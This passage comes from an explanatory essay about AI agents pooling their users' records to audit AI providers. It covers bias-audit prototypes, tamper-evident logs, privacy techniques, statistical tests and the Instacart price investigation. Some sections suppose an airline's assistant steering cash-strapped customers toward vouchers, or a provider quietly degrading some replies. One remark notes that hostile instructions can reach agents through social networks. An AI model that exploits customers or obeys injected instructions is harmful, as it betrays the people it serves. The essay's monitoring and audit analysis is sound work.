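Each agent in that experiment learned only from its own user's purchases. Sharing the records would let a new customer's agent benefit from thousands of earlier purchases, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. Nobody appears to be running a pool in which ordinary users' agents share records to monitor an AI provider, although a small or private one could exist unnoticed.

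### The nearest prototypes

People have tried parts of the process by hand. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *WeAudit*, a website where users look for harmful behaviour in an AI image generator. A user can enter two prompts and see the resulting images side by side. The user then fills in a report form, describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users can discuss the report, and a separate group checks whether it is clear and whether they understand the complaint.

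Forty-five students used the site to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion and filed 164 reports. About three-quarters of these compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry reviewed the results and found the reports useful, though the study did not track whether any company changed a product.

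The students concentrated on familiar problems, so race and gender made up 69% of the labels for affected groups, and nobody filed a report about income combined with age. Agents that record every interaction automatically would not depend on users guessing where to look. The researchers hired 84 people online to check the reports, and on average about 80% of checkers understood why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases every researcher understood the complaint but most checkers did not, and the researchers suspect that these reporters came from groups with few members among the checkers. A pool that let members vote on which complaints make sense could therefore dismiss complaints from small groups.

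*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for bias and left the judging to people. The researchers made 804 pairings of an everyday activity with race, gender identity or political ideology. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices and then played 20 invented people from every group. In one case, all the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The search found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. This does not show how common such bias is, because the software could rewrite a situation up to three times if no difference appeared, and the researchers did not adjust their statistical tests for the extra attempts.

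Next, 500 people compared pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and chose which case more urgently needed review, making 8,010 choices in all. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still identified 70 cases as clearly more or less urgent than the rest, while random choices would have produced about 17. But people sometimes dismissed a stereotype because it seemed true to life. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306. A pool would also have to choose what to review, since software can find more differences than anyone has time to investigate, and a popular vote would miss some that deserve attention.

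Neither prototype shows how a service treats different customers, because the students all tested the same public model and the atlas used invented characters. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) comes closer. In that study, AI agents operated accounts on the social network X, 80 for each type of user. The researchers randomly varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see and kept the agents' behaviour the same. In a *matched comparison* like this, the accounts differ in a known way, so a difference in treatment points to a cause. X's feed did respond to these attributes, and the same change could make some content more visible to one type of user and less visible to another. The method needs no volunteers' private data, but it can detect only treatment that the researchers thought to test and that their artificial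 accounts triggered.

### From one conversation to a finding

Suppose an airline's assistant steers customers with money trouble toward a voucher instead of a larger refund, as in the earlier experiment. To catch this, each pool member's agent would first record every conversation, good or bad: the request, the reply, the date, the customer's choice and how it turned out.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a procedure for auditing AI agents. It sets out what an auditor should know about every record behind a finding, including its origin, whether the observation was completed, the population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. For instance, if a chat broke off before the assistant made a recommendation, the pool should not count it as a case of honest advice.

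The pool could lack the records to show how providers treat the users whom agents stereotype. Alexander and colleagues found that their simulated Native American characters tended to choose informal channels over forms and apps. They point out that a real agent with this habit might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving its user with less evidence for a later complaint.

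Someone could also alter a record later. *Auditable Agents* (2026) builds on tamper-evident logging, a technique that makes such changes visible. In a simple version, every entry contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. This would not catch an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. *Auditable Agents* also stresses logging an agent's intermediate steps, such as retries and fallbacks. If an agent asked the airline's assistant three times and saved only the best reply, the log would make the airline look better than it was.

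Next, the agents must put their records into a common format. Prices and dates are easy to standardize, but someone or something has to decide whether a reply "recommended the voucher" and whether the customer "mentioned money trouble". A language model can do this at scale, though it makes mistakes. People also find it hard. Deng and colleagues received dozens of reports that were difficult to interpret, even with a structured form.

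The agent should remove personal details before the record leaves the user's control. Software can delete names and booking numbers fairly easily. The remark about money is also personal, but without it the pooled records can't show which users the assistant is exploiting. *PromptPET* (2026), which proposes disguising a user's prompts before they reach the provider, describes a similar tradeoff, since an agent performs better when the user reveals more.

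Sending a record to the pool also reveals that the sender belongs to it. A provider that could see this traffic might learn which users to treat well. Agents could send records through a relay that hides their origin, but an agent hosted by the provider would have a hard time keeping its membership secret.

The pool then has to group comparable cases. If it compares everyone who mentioned money trouble with everyone who didn't, it may find a difference with an innocent explanation. People short of money buy more non-refundable tickets, and for some of those tickets a voucher may be the best offer. If the pool compares only customers with the same fare, route, week and reason for cancelling, it may have only two people left. The agents also add variation, since one may describe its user's situation bluntly and another politely.

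Once the pool has groups, it tests whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. It can miss a real difference or raise a *false alarm*, a finding of unequal treatment where there was only chance, error or harmless variation. If real records suggest that customers with money trouble get worse advice, agents can use matched artificial accounts to ask the airline the same question with and without the remark about money. If the advice is worse with the remark, the two results together would be much stronger evidence than either method could give alone.

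Finally, the pool decides whether to publish an accusation or warn its members privately. A public accusation puts pressure on the airline but can damage an honest company if it is wrong. A private warning is safer and can go out sooner, but it leaves other customers unprotected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* requires a named person to sign an audit's conclusion and lets that person withhold it. This would slow a pool down, but a wrongly accused company would have someone to hold responsible.

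### Who would run the pool

The simplest arrangement would be for a single company or charity to run the pool. The operator could enforce one format, check that members are real and employ people to investigate. The law could also impose duties on it. Van Loo argues that some consumer agents should owe their customers a legal duty of loyalty, because people tend to trust such agents too much or can't judge their work.

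A central archive of people's financial worries, medical questions and complaints would, however, attract hackers and lawsuits. The operator would also need income, and the providers it monitors have the most money to offer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* addresses such conflicts of interest by mapping who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, and by comparing the models that the auditor and the audited system run on. By that standard, a pool that used a provider's own model to search for that provider's misconduct would compromise its independence, even if the provider paid it nothing.

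A consumer cooperative would belong to its members, who could elect its managers and limit what they do with the data. Its weakness would probably be its size. Van Loo reports that American cooperatives quadrupled their membership between 1933 and 1940 but never accounted for more than 1.5% of retail sales. If a pool covered only 1.5% of a provider's users, then in the earlier worked example the provider could profitably exploit about 22,000 people, compared with 2,400 at 10% coverage. A pool might reach a larger share than those cooperatives did, because people would only have to join once rather than keep shopping there. Still, a cooperative would have to persuade people to join, while a company that makes popular agents could add pooling for millions of existing customers.

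In a peer-to-peer network, agents would exchange records directly, with no central archive for anyone to buy, hack or seize. But nobody would be in charge of admitting members. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows the risk of open membership. It is an ordinary website and doesn't monitor providers, but anyone's agent could join. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that within days the site displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, most of which had never posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that a spam campaign published 4,999 posts in a single minute on the network's fourth day. If a pool required 20 reports to make an accusation, that many reports could support 249 accusations.

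*Behind the Prompt* (Ghosh Dastidar, 2026) studied 370,000 posts by 47,000 agents on a network of this kind and concluded that outsiders can't tell whether an agent acted on its own or on its owner's orders. Statistics about many agents could still sort them into meaningful levels of quality. A peer-to-peer pool might therefore identify trustworthy members over time, but it could not verify an individual report this way. Its members would also read text written by strangers' agents, and *When Agents Talk* warns that hostile instructions can reach an agent through ordinary social activity and lead it to act elsewhere. A pool could reduce this risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as a price or a yes-or-no answer, and refusing free text.

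The best arrangement may be a mixture in which members own the organisation and elect its managers, while a central server does the calculations without seeing any individual's record. Kapoor and colleagues suggest something similar for transactions between agents, in which independent clearinghouses check for fraud and collusion. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would perform one narrow function. The same reasoning would apply to a pool only if its server kept no archive that could be used for other purposes.

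### Why comparable records identify people

Suppose a pool has 100,000 members and sorts their records by 200 cities, eight age bands and three subscription plans. This makes 4,800 groups with an average of about 21 members each. If it also sorts by 20 occupations, the average falls to about one member, which is too few to compare people within a group. It also weakens privacy. If a nurse in her forties is the only one in her city on her plan, anyone who knows those details and sees the records can read what she asked the provider, even if her record has no name on it.

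Real groups are also uneven, so people with unusual jobs, illnesses or backgrounds become identifiable first. Many of the people a provider might single out are among them. The most useful finding, that the airline exploits a certain kind of customer, makes those customers easier to identify the more precisely it describes them.

Style can also identify people. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* presents evidence, from Moltbook agents matched with their human owners through public links, that owners' behaviour carries over to their agents. Deleting an owner's name from an agent's report might therefore not hide the owner.

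*Secure aggregation* lets a server learn a total without learning anyone's contribution. Suppose three agents want to count how many of them received the voucher recommendation, and their answers are 1, 0 and 1. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number. Ann and Ben choose 37, Ann and Cal choose 12, and Ben and Cal choose 50. In each pair, one agent adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it:

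- Ann's agent sends 1 + 37 + 12 = 50.
- Ben's agent sends 0 − 37 + 50 = 13.
- Cal's agent sends 1 − 12 − 50 = −61.

The server adds these and gets 2, which is correct because every secret number cancels. Each message on its own looks random. (Practical systems use much larger numbers, and let the remaining agents repair the total if one goes offline.)

The server now has a count but can't inspect the conversations behind it. It can't ask Ben's agent why it answered 0, and if Cal's agent had reported 1,000 instead of 1, the total would be wrong and the server couldn't tell which agent caused the error. Some systems add cryptographic proofs that every answer is within the permitted range, which would rule out 1,000 but not a false answer within that range.

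Totals can also reveal a person's data. If the pool reports 20 victims on Monday and 21 on Tuesday, and only Ann joined in between, anyone who knows this can tell that she was a victim. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to what the pool publishes. If two sets of records differ only in one person's data, the probability of publishing any particular result from one set must be at most e^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect what the pool publishes, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

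### What privacy costs in reports

Members who don't trust the server at all can add the noise themselves. In *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions, chance partly decides each answer. In a common version, an agent tells the truth half the time. Otherwise it flips a coin and reports "affected" for heads and "not affected" for tails.

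An affected user's agent then reports "affected" 75% of the time, because it tells the truth in 50% of cases and gets heads in another 25%. An unaffected user's agent does so 25% of the time. The two probabilities differ by a factor of three, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If the provider mistreats 1% of users, someone whose agent reports "affected" has only a 2.9% chance of being one of them, which gives the user plausible deniability.

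The pool can still estimate the share of users affected. If that share is p, the expected share of "affected" reports is 0.25 + 0.5p, so the pool subtracts 0.25 from the share it observes and doubles the result. With 10,000 reports and p at 1%, the expected number of "affected" reports is 2,550, against 2,500 if the provider had mistreated nobody. But chance alone typically moves the count by about 44, so the extra 50 are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

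The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is twice the square root of 0.255 × 0.745 / 10,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. With truthful reports, it would be about 0.1 points. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of reports, the pool needs about 77 times as many randomised reports to match that, or 770,000 instead of 10,000.

| Share of users affected | Standard error, 10,000 truthful reports | Standard error, 10,000 randomised reports | Reports needed for equal precision |
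|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 4 times as many |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 9 times as many |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 77 times as many |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 0.9 points | 750 times as many |

Randomised response is therefore practical for detecting a change that affects half of all users, but detecting selective exploitation takes a very large number of reports. Repetition makes the trade-off worse. If an agent draws fresh random numbers for the same fact every week, the noise averages out and the true answer can be inferred. Ten such reports allow the two probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 3^10, or about 59,000, which is hardly any protection. The agent can instead reuse its first randomised answer, but then the later reports add no information.

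Adding noise to the total requires far fewer reports. With the same ε of 1.1, the pool can count the truthful reports and add one random number with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If 100 of 10,000 members are affected, chance already moves that count by about 10, so the noise makes almost no difference. The pool needs only about 2% more reports than it would without noise, compared with 77 times as many under randomised response. Members would normally have to trust the server with their true answers, but secure aggregation removes most of that need. Each agent can add a tiny part of the noise to its answer before masking it, so the server sees only the noisy total.

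This trade-off is for a single count, but a pool looking for unknown victims needs many. Suppose it publishes 100 overlapping breakdowns by age, health, debt and so on, under the same overall privacy guarantee. The simplest method divides ε among them, which raises the noise in each to a standard deviation of about 129, too much to reliably detect the 100 affected members. Publishing fewer breakdowns would make each one more accurate, and a larger pool would make victims easier to detect however many breakdowns it published.

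Warning individual members requires much less disclosure. The pool can publish a benchmark, for example that the assistant recommended the voucher to 20% of customers who were owed a larger refund. Each agent then compares its user's history with that figure. The comparison runs on the user's device, so nobody else learns whether the agent found a problem.

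## Telling unequal treatment from chance

If the airline's assistant recommended the voucher to 20% of customers who were owed a larger refund, a member's agent may find that its user was one of them. That alone doesn't show that the assistant treated the user differently, because the user may have been among the 20% by chance. To establish unequal treatment, a pool has to rule out innocent explanations, starting with chance.

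### Why complaints prove little

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a good service gives some bad answers. If an honest provider treats its million users alike, and 1% of them get a poor answer by chance, that is 10,000 people. If 5% of them complain, the pool receives 500 true complaints, 25 times the number that counted as convincing in the earlier worked example.

Users also ask different questions, and those who ask harder ones get more wrong answers. The service itself changes too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on how TikTok's feed adapts to a user. One of the original studies, from more than three years before, had found that following an account affected the feed most, but in the new experiments watching a video had the strongest effect. Changes to TikTok's algorithm may not explain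 all of the difference. Choosing another measure of personalisation could produce completely different findings, and TikTok may not have counted some of the test accounts' likes and follows. When users' reports from different months conflict, the service may therefore have changed, or the reports may only have measured it differently.

People report bad experiences more readily than good ones, and some groups complain more than others. Complaints are still useful as leads. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that voluntary reports are biased, but cites an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections. Users' own explanations are less dependable. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes people who suspected that Twitter's photo-cropping software preferred red ties to blue ones. They tested the theory by swapping the ties of two politicians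 in a picture, and it proved wrong. Other users suspected Booking.com of inflating its lowest review scores, and their tests confirmed it.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how complaints can reveal that a group is harmed more often than average. The method compares the group's share of complaints with its share of users. Suppose people who mention money trouble are 10% of an airline's customers but file 17.5% of the complaints, or 1.75 times their share. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average customer to report a given harm, they must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average customer (1.75 / 1.25). But if they could be twice as likely to report it, the same complaints don't show that they are harmed more often.

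Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They searched 29 groups defined by age and sex, and assumed that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. One version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. They ran the test in hindsight, on a side effect they already knew to look for. If agents logged every interaction, a pool would need no assumption about who complains, although the people who join may still differ from those who don't.

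### Matched comparisons and the permutation test

A matched comparison avoids most of these problems if the pool sends its requests at the same time and randomly chooses which accounts will differ.

Suppose the pool opens eight accounts with the airline and randomly picks four of them to mention that money is tight. All eight ask the same question in the same minute. A grader who doesn't know which accounts made the remark scores the advice from 0 to 10:

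- With the remark: 2, 3, 4 and 6, an average of 3.75.
- Without it: 5, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 7.25.

If the remark had no effect, each account would have received the same score in either group, and the low scores landed in the first group only because of the random draw. A *permutation test* calculates how often a random draw would do that. There are 70 ways to pick four accounts out of eight, and only the actual draw and the one that picks the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 give the first group a total of 15 or less. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large in 2 draws out of 70, or 2.9%. This figure is the *p-value*. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%.

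The pool has to decide beforehand whether to test only for worse advice to people short of money or for better advice as well. If it tests for both, it must also count the two draws that favour them by as much, which raises the p-value to 5.7%.

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) favoured this test for studying how websites use visitors' data because it requires little knowledge of how the website works. In one experiment they ran ten browsers at once, sent five of them, chosen at random, to car websites, and then collected the ads that Google showed to all ten on a newspaper's site. Five browsers out of ten can be picked in 252 ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/252, or 0.4%. Over 20 repetitions, a test based on keywords in the ads was significant 18 times and reached that minimum 13 times. Tschantz and colleagues point out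 that an earlier study by another team used only three browsers, so its p-value could never fall below about 17%, however different the ads were.

A standard test that assumes independent observations gave p-values below 10⁻³² on the same ads. That confidence is unwarranted, because ads shown to the same browser are related to one another. A pool could easily make the same mistake. Fifty bad replies to one user are good evidence of how the provider treats that user, but they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about how it treats similar people.

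Few pools could run all their accounts at the same moment, so an update to the service between runs could look like unequal treatment. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes a tool called AdFisher, which runs browsers in batches, compares each browser only with others in its batch, and then combines the results. To avoid mistaking an update for unequal treatment, a pool could treat each week as a batch in the same way.

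### How many requests a pool needs

Suppose a provider secretly degrades 0.03% of requests. Anthropic expected one safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 to affect that share of traffic, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The rest of this example is invented. Graders score the replies, and degrading a reply lowers its score by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. A typical degraded reply would then score lower than 84% of normal ones.

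A random sample of 10,000 requests contains three degraded ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.9997^10,000, or 95%. So even a pool this small probably contains some evidence, but its members can't pick it out because about 1,600 of the normal replies are just as bad. The 95% assumes that the requests come from many different people. If the provider degrades only requests from 0.1% of accounts, and the pool's 10,000 requests come from 100 members, there is less than a 10% chance that at least one member is affected.

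The pool could instead compare averages, for example from before and after the practice began. Degrading 0.03% of requests by one standard deviation lowers the average by only 0.0003 standard deviations. With n requests in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result (a *power* of 80%), the true difference has to be 2.8 times as large as that: 1.96 times to reach significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 so that four results in five clear the bar. If d is the true difference in standard deviations, the number of requests needed in each group is

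n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

With d at 0.0003, this comes to roughly 170 million requests per group. If the pool knows exactly which kind of request the provider degrades, it can compare those requests with similar ones that the provider leaves alone. Then d is 1, and 16 requests per group are enough.

A pool will rarely know in advance which groups a provider treats differently, but it can search for them. If it tests 10,000 possible groupings at the 5% level, about 500 will look significant even if the provider treats everyone the same. The *Bonferroni correction* addresses this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each grouping is tested at the 0.0005% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the search below 5%. The stricter standard replaces 1.96 with 4.57 in the calculation, which raises the number of requests needed per group from 16 to about 60.

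| Share of the suspect group that is degraded | Requests per group, if the pool knows where to look | Requests per group, if it searches 10,000 groupings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 60 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| 1% | 160,000 | 590,000 |
| 0.03% (no grouping) | 170 million | 650 million |

Searching 10,000 groupings makes unequal treatment less than four times as hard to detect, while having no grouping makes it about ten million times as hard. The size of the pool therefore matters much less than whether its records include the trait that triggers the bad treatment. A random collection of 200,000 requests would contain about 60 degraded ones, which is enough if the pool can separate them from the rest.

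The number of requests needed per group rises slowly as the search covers more groupings. About 140 traits can form 10,000 pairs, and searching all of them would take 60 requests per group. Searching all 450,000 or so triples would take 76. Finding 76 members who share three traits may be harder than doing the statistics.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groupings overlap, as these do. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses a form of permutation testing instead. The software creates many artificial datasets in which the audited system is unbiased, searches each one in the same way as the real data, and records the strongest pattern it finds. The real finding counts only if it is stronger than 95% of these patterns. This takes far more computing because the software repeats the whole search for every dataset.

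A pool that checks its records every day and stops at the first significant result is also more likely to raise a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance to about 19%. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests, which let an auditor check continually and stop at any time. Dai and colleagues use one that works like a series of bets. The pool starts with an imaginary dollar. With each new report, it bets that the group is overrepresented, at odds that give it no advantage unless it is. If the group is not overrepresented, the pool's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks. To keep that limit while searching 10,000 groupings, it would have to reach $200,000 in one of them. Because winnings compound, that takes only about four times as long as reaching $20.

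### False alarms and missed cases

Stricter tests accuse fewer honest providers but miss more real cases. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 groupings hide real mistreatment, all of it one standard deviation in size:

| Significance level for each test | Requests per group | Expected false alarms | Real cases found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 500 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 16 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
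| 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 60 | 0.05 | 8 |

With 16 requests per group, no setting works well. At the 5% level, more than 98% of the accusations would be false, and with the Bonferroni correction the pool would probably find nothing. More data solves the problem, but a pool may not have 60 comparable records for a small group.

A pool can also split the work into two stages. It first screens its members' records at the 5% level, publishes nothing, and gets about 508 suspicions, 8 of them real. It then tests each suspicion with a matched comparison on new accounts. After correcting for 508 tests, each comparison needs 45 requests per group, or about 46,000 requests for all of them. This should confirm six of the ten real cases, with at most a 5% chance of any false accusation. The second stage needs new data because the old records already contain any coincidence that raised a suspicion.

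The final test should be stricter or looser depending on how the result will be used, since a public accusation needs much stronger evidence than a private warning. A search that finds no unequal treatment does not clear the provider. Datta and colleagues note that experiments like theirs can show that an effect exists but can't prove that there is none.

### Test accounts and real users

The second stage relies on test accounts, which AI agents can now run in large numbers. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the audit of the social network X described earlier, ran 1,120 of them for 24 days, starting on US election day in November 2024. The researchers invented 14 people, using census data for their backgrounds and survey research for their politics, and had GPT-4o play each person in 80 accounts. Of these, 20 showed X the person's original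 profile, 20 showed a different age through the birth date, 20 a different gender through the display name, and 20 a different location through the internet address.

Each account browsed eight times a day, half the time on the feed that X's algorithm selects and half on the chronological feed of accounts it followed. The researchers measured how much the algorithm amplified certain kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts. The two feeds showed the accounts more than 200,000 posts in all.

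Changing the profiles had little effect on average across the 14 people. Only 2 of 18 average effects were significant. An older age increased the algorithm's extra share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its extra share of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual people, however, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests of all the person-level effects on each kind of content were significant for all six kinds. These effects ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled out in the average, so a pool that measured only averages would have missed them.

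The audit can't show which of the 26 effects are real, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. By the formula above, comparing 20 accounts with 20 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The accounts were also new, the election made the period unusual, and GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do. In the most striking result, the algorithm raised exposure to toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning characters and had no clear effect for right-leaning ones. This contrast did not come from random assignment. The characters' politics also determined whom they followed and what they liked, so X may have been responding to their behaviour.

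Test accounts also have drawbacks. X suspended 21 of the 48 artificial accounts used in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025). *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that findings from artificial accounts may not hold for real people.

Real accounts have histories, which can affect the answers they get. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) had 800 people put the same 13 prompts to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. It compared their answers with those the same models gave when accessed directly, without any history. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history but only 35% of the time in real accounts. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the chat apps and direct access. When the researchers tried to imitate real users by giving the models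 strangers' old conversations, the recommendations varied less than those real users received. Short written profiles made them vary about as much or more, though not necessarily in the same way.

An agent using a test account can say that money is tight, but the account has no two-year record of accepting every upgrade and never asking for a refund. A provider that chose its victims by such a record would leave most test accounts alone. Members' real records would include these victims, but members' circumstances aren't assigned at random, so a gap between two groups may have another cause. Suppose the airline's assistant recommends vouchers to 40% of people with non-refundable tickets and 10% of people with refundable ones, whatever they say about money. If two-thirds of customers who are short of money hold non-refundable tickets, against one-third of other customers, the assistant will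 recommend vouchers to 30% of those short of money and 20% of the others. The pool can correct for ticket type if agents record it, but there may be other differences that they don't record.

A pool could get some of both advantages by running experiments from its members' own accounts. With permission, each agent would send an agreed question and decide at random whether to include the remark about money. That would test how the remark affects the provider's treatment of people with real histories. It couldn't show the effect of the histories, since nobody can assign those at random. Another drawback is that the provider would remember the remark.

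### What a difference shows about motive

Even a perfect experiment doesn't show why a provider treats people differently. Datta and colleagues used AdFisher to set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male for some simulated users and female for others, then had them all visit job-related websites. Google showed the male users more ads from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. Random assignment showed that the gender setting caused the difference, but not who was responsible. The advertiser or Google might have chosen to target men, or software might have learned that men were more likely to click.

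In another AdFisher experiment, simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse began to see ads for a rehabilitation centre. The centre's own website was among those they had visited, so Datta and colleagues suspected ordinary "remarketing", which shows people ads for sites they have already been to. In that case, Google need not have inferred an addiction. The researchers still thought that the ads broke Google's rule against remarketing based on health information. They also described the gender difference as discrimination, whether or not anyone had intended it, because women lost the same opportunity either way.

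A pool can narrow down the explanations with more matched comparisons. If the airline's assistant also suggests cheaper flights and free alternatives to people who say that money is tight, it may simply be trying too hard to save them money. If it changes its advice only when the change saves the airline money, exploitation becomes more likely, though training could have produced that pattern without anyone choosing it. The provider holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the assistant's instructions, its training data and the company's internal messages. A pool can't demand that evidence, though a court or regulator can.

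The pool's first finding should therefore report only who got worse treatment, by how much, and which explanations the pool has ruled out. That is enough to warn members and ask the provider for a correction. If the provider acknowledges the finding and the gap remains months later, the provider can no longer claim it was unaware of the gap.

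## Finding price differences by comparing shoppers

Prices are easier to compare than advice because nobody has to grade them. If two people see different prices for the same box of cereal at the same store and the same moment, the seller is treating them differently, though the comparison doesn't show why. In September 2025, volunteers made this comparison on Instacart, which calls itself the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. Their test is the clearest case so far of customers combining their experiences to expose something none of them could see alone, though they used video calls and screenshots instead of AI agents.

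### The Instacart investigation

The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative ran the investigation with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. They recruited 437 people for five tests, each at a different store (three Safeways and two Targets). In four of the tests, shoppers joined an hour-long video call, and researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 items into their Instacart baskets. The shoppers chose to collect the order or gave the store's address for delivery, so that distance could not affect the price. They then took screenshots, answered questions about themselves and left without buying anything. The fifth group did the same together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Their results looked like the others', which suggests that the shoppers' locations didn't explain the price differences.

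Only 193 of the 437 submissions were usable. Some people would not create an Instacart account or had trouble with the screenshots. Others chose the wrong store, or an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one.

In the usable records, 74% of the items had more than one price. For these items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total.

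At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. A group with a low basket total could still have the highest price for peanut butter. One would expect this pattern if software had assigned shoppers to groups and given each group its own price list.

The most quoted result was that such differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. Groundwork took Instacart's estimate of grocery spending, $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for a household of four. It multiplied that total by 7%, the gap between the most expensive basket and the cheapest. A family would pay that much extra only if it bought all its groceries at stores running such tests and was always in the most expensive group, and only compared with a family that was always in the cheapest group.

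Most shoppers would lose less. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, the gap was also about 7%, but nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals. Based on the shares Groundwork reports, the average shopper there would have paid about 2% more than the minimum, or $340 a year at the same level of spending. In Seattle, 92% of shoppers would have paid at least 4.8% more than the minimum. But when so few people get the lowest price, that price may be a discount and not a sign of a surcharge for everyone else. Each test also lasted a single session, so the results don't show whether a family stays in the same group from week to week.

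### Random prices, not personal ones

To check whether Instacart had singled out particular people, the researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart. They also ran regressions to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The differences they found were small and not statistically meaningful.

This is good evidence against strong targeting but weaker evidence against slight targeting. If the 193 shoppers are split into two equal groups, the formula from the previous section gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Also, the researchers asked about shopping history only in the two Target tests.

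Instacart's reply is consistent with the result. The company said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retailers took part and most customers saw the standard price, but that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Instacart had bought the software, Eversight, in 2022, and assured retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". If the company's account is right, the tests were differential treatment but not selective exploitation, because nobody chose which customers saw higher prices.

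The companies' answers to the questions also explained how Instacart set its prices for Target products, which the screenshots could not show. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge of its own and had been testing how large that charge should be.

### Earlier price checks

Researchers have compared prices across shoppers for more than a decade and have found many differences but little personal targeting. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013) described a browser extension called $heriff. When a user highlighted a price, the extension requested the same page from 14 places around the world and displayed the results. After 340 people had used it, the researchers collected 188,000 prices from 21 retailers, most of which had price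 gaps of 10% to 30%. Prices varied by location, and Finland was the most expensive place to shop from. But when the researchers browsed as an affluent shopper and as a thrifty one, from the same place at the same time, they saw the same prices.

A year later Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, used the accounts of more than 300 real people on 16 shopping and travel sites. Their main contribution was a way to measure noise. In every experiment they ran one account twice with identical settings. Any difference between the two runs had to be noise, so they counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. They found some form of personalisation on nine sites. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave members lower hotel prices, while Expedia and Hotels.com were running experiments that steered some users towards more expensive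 hotels.

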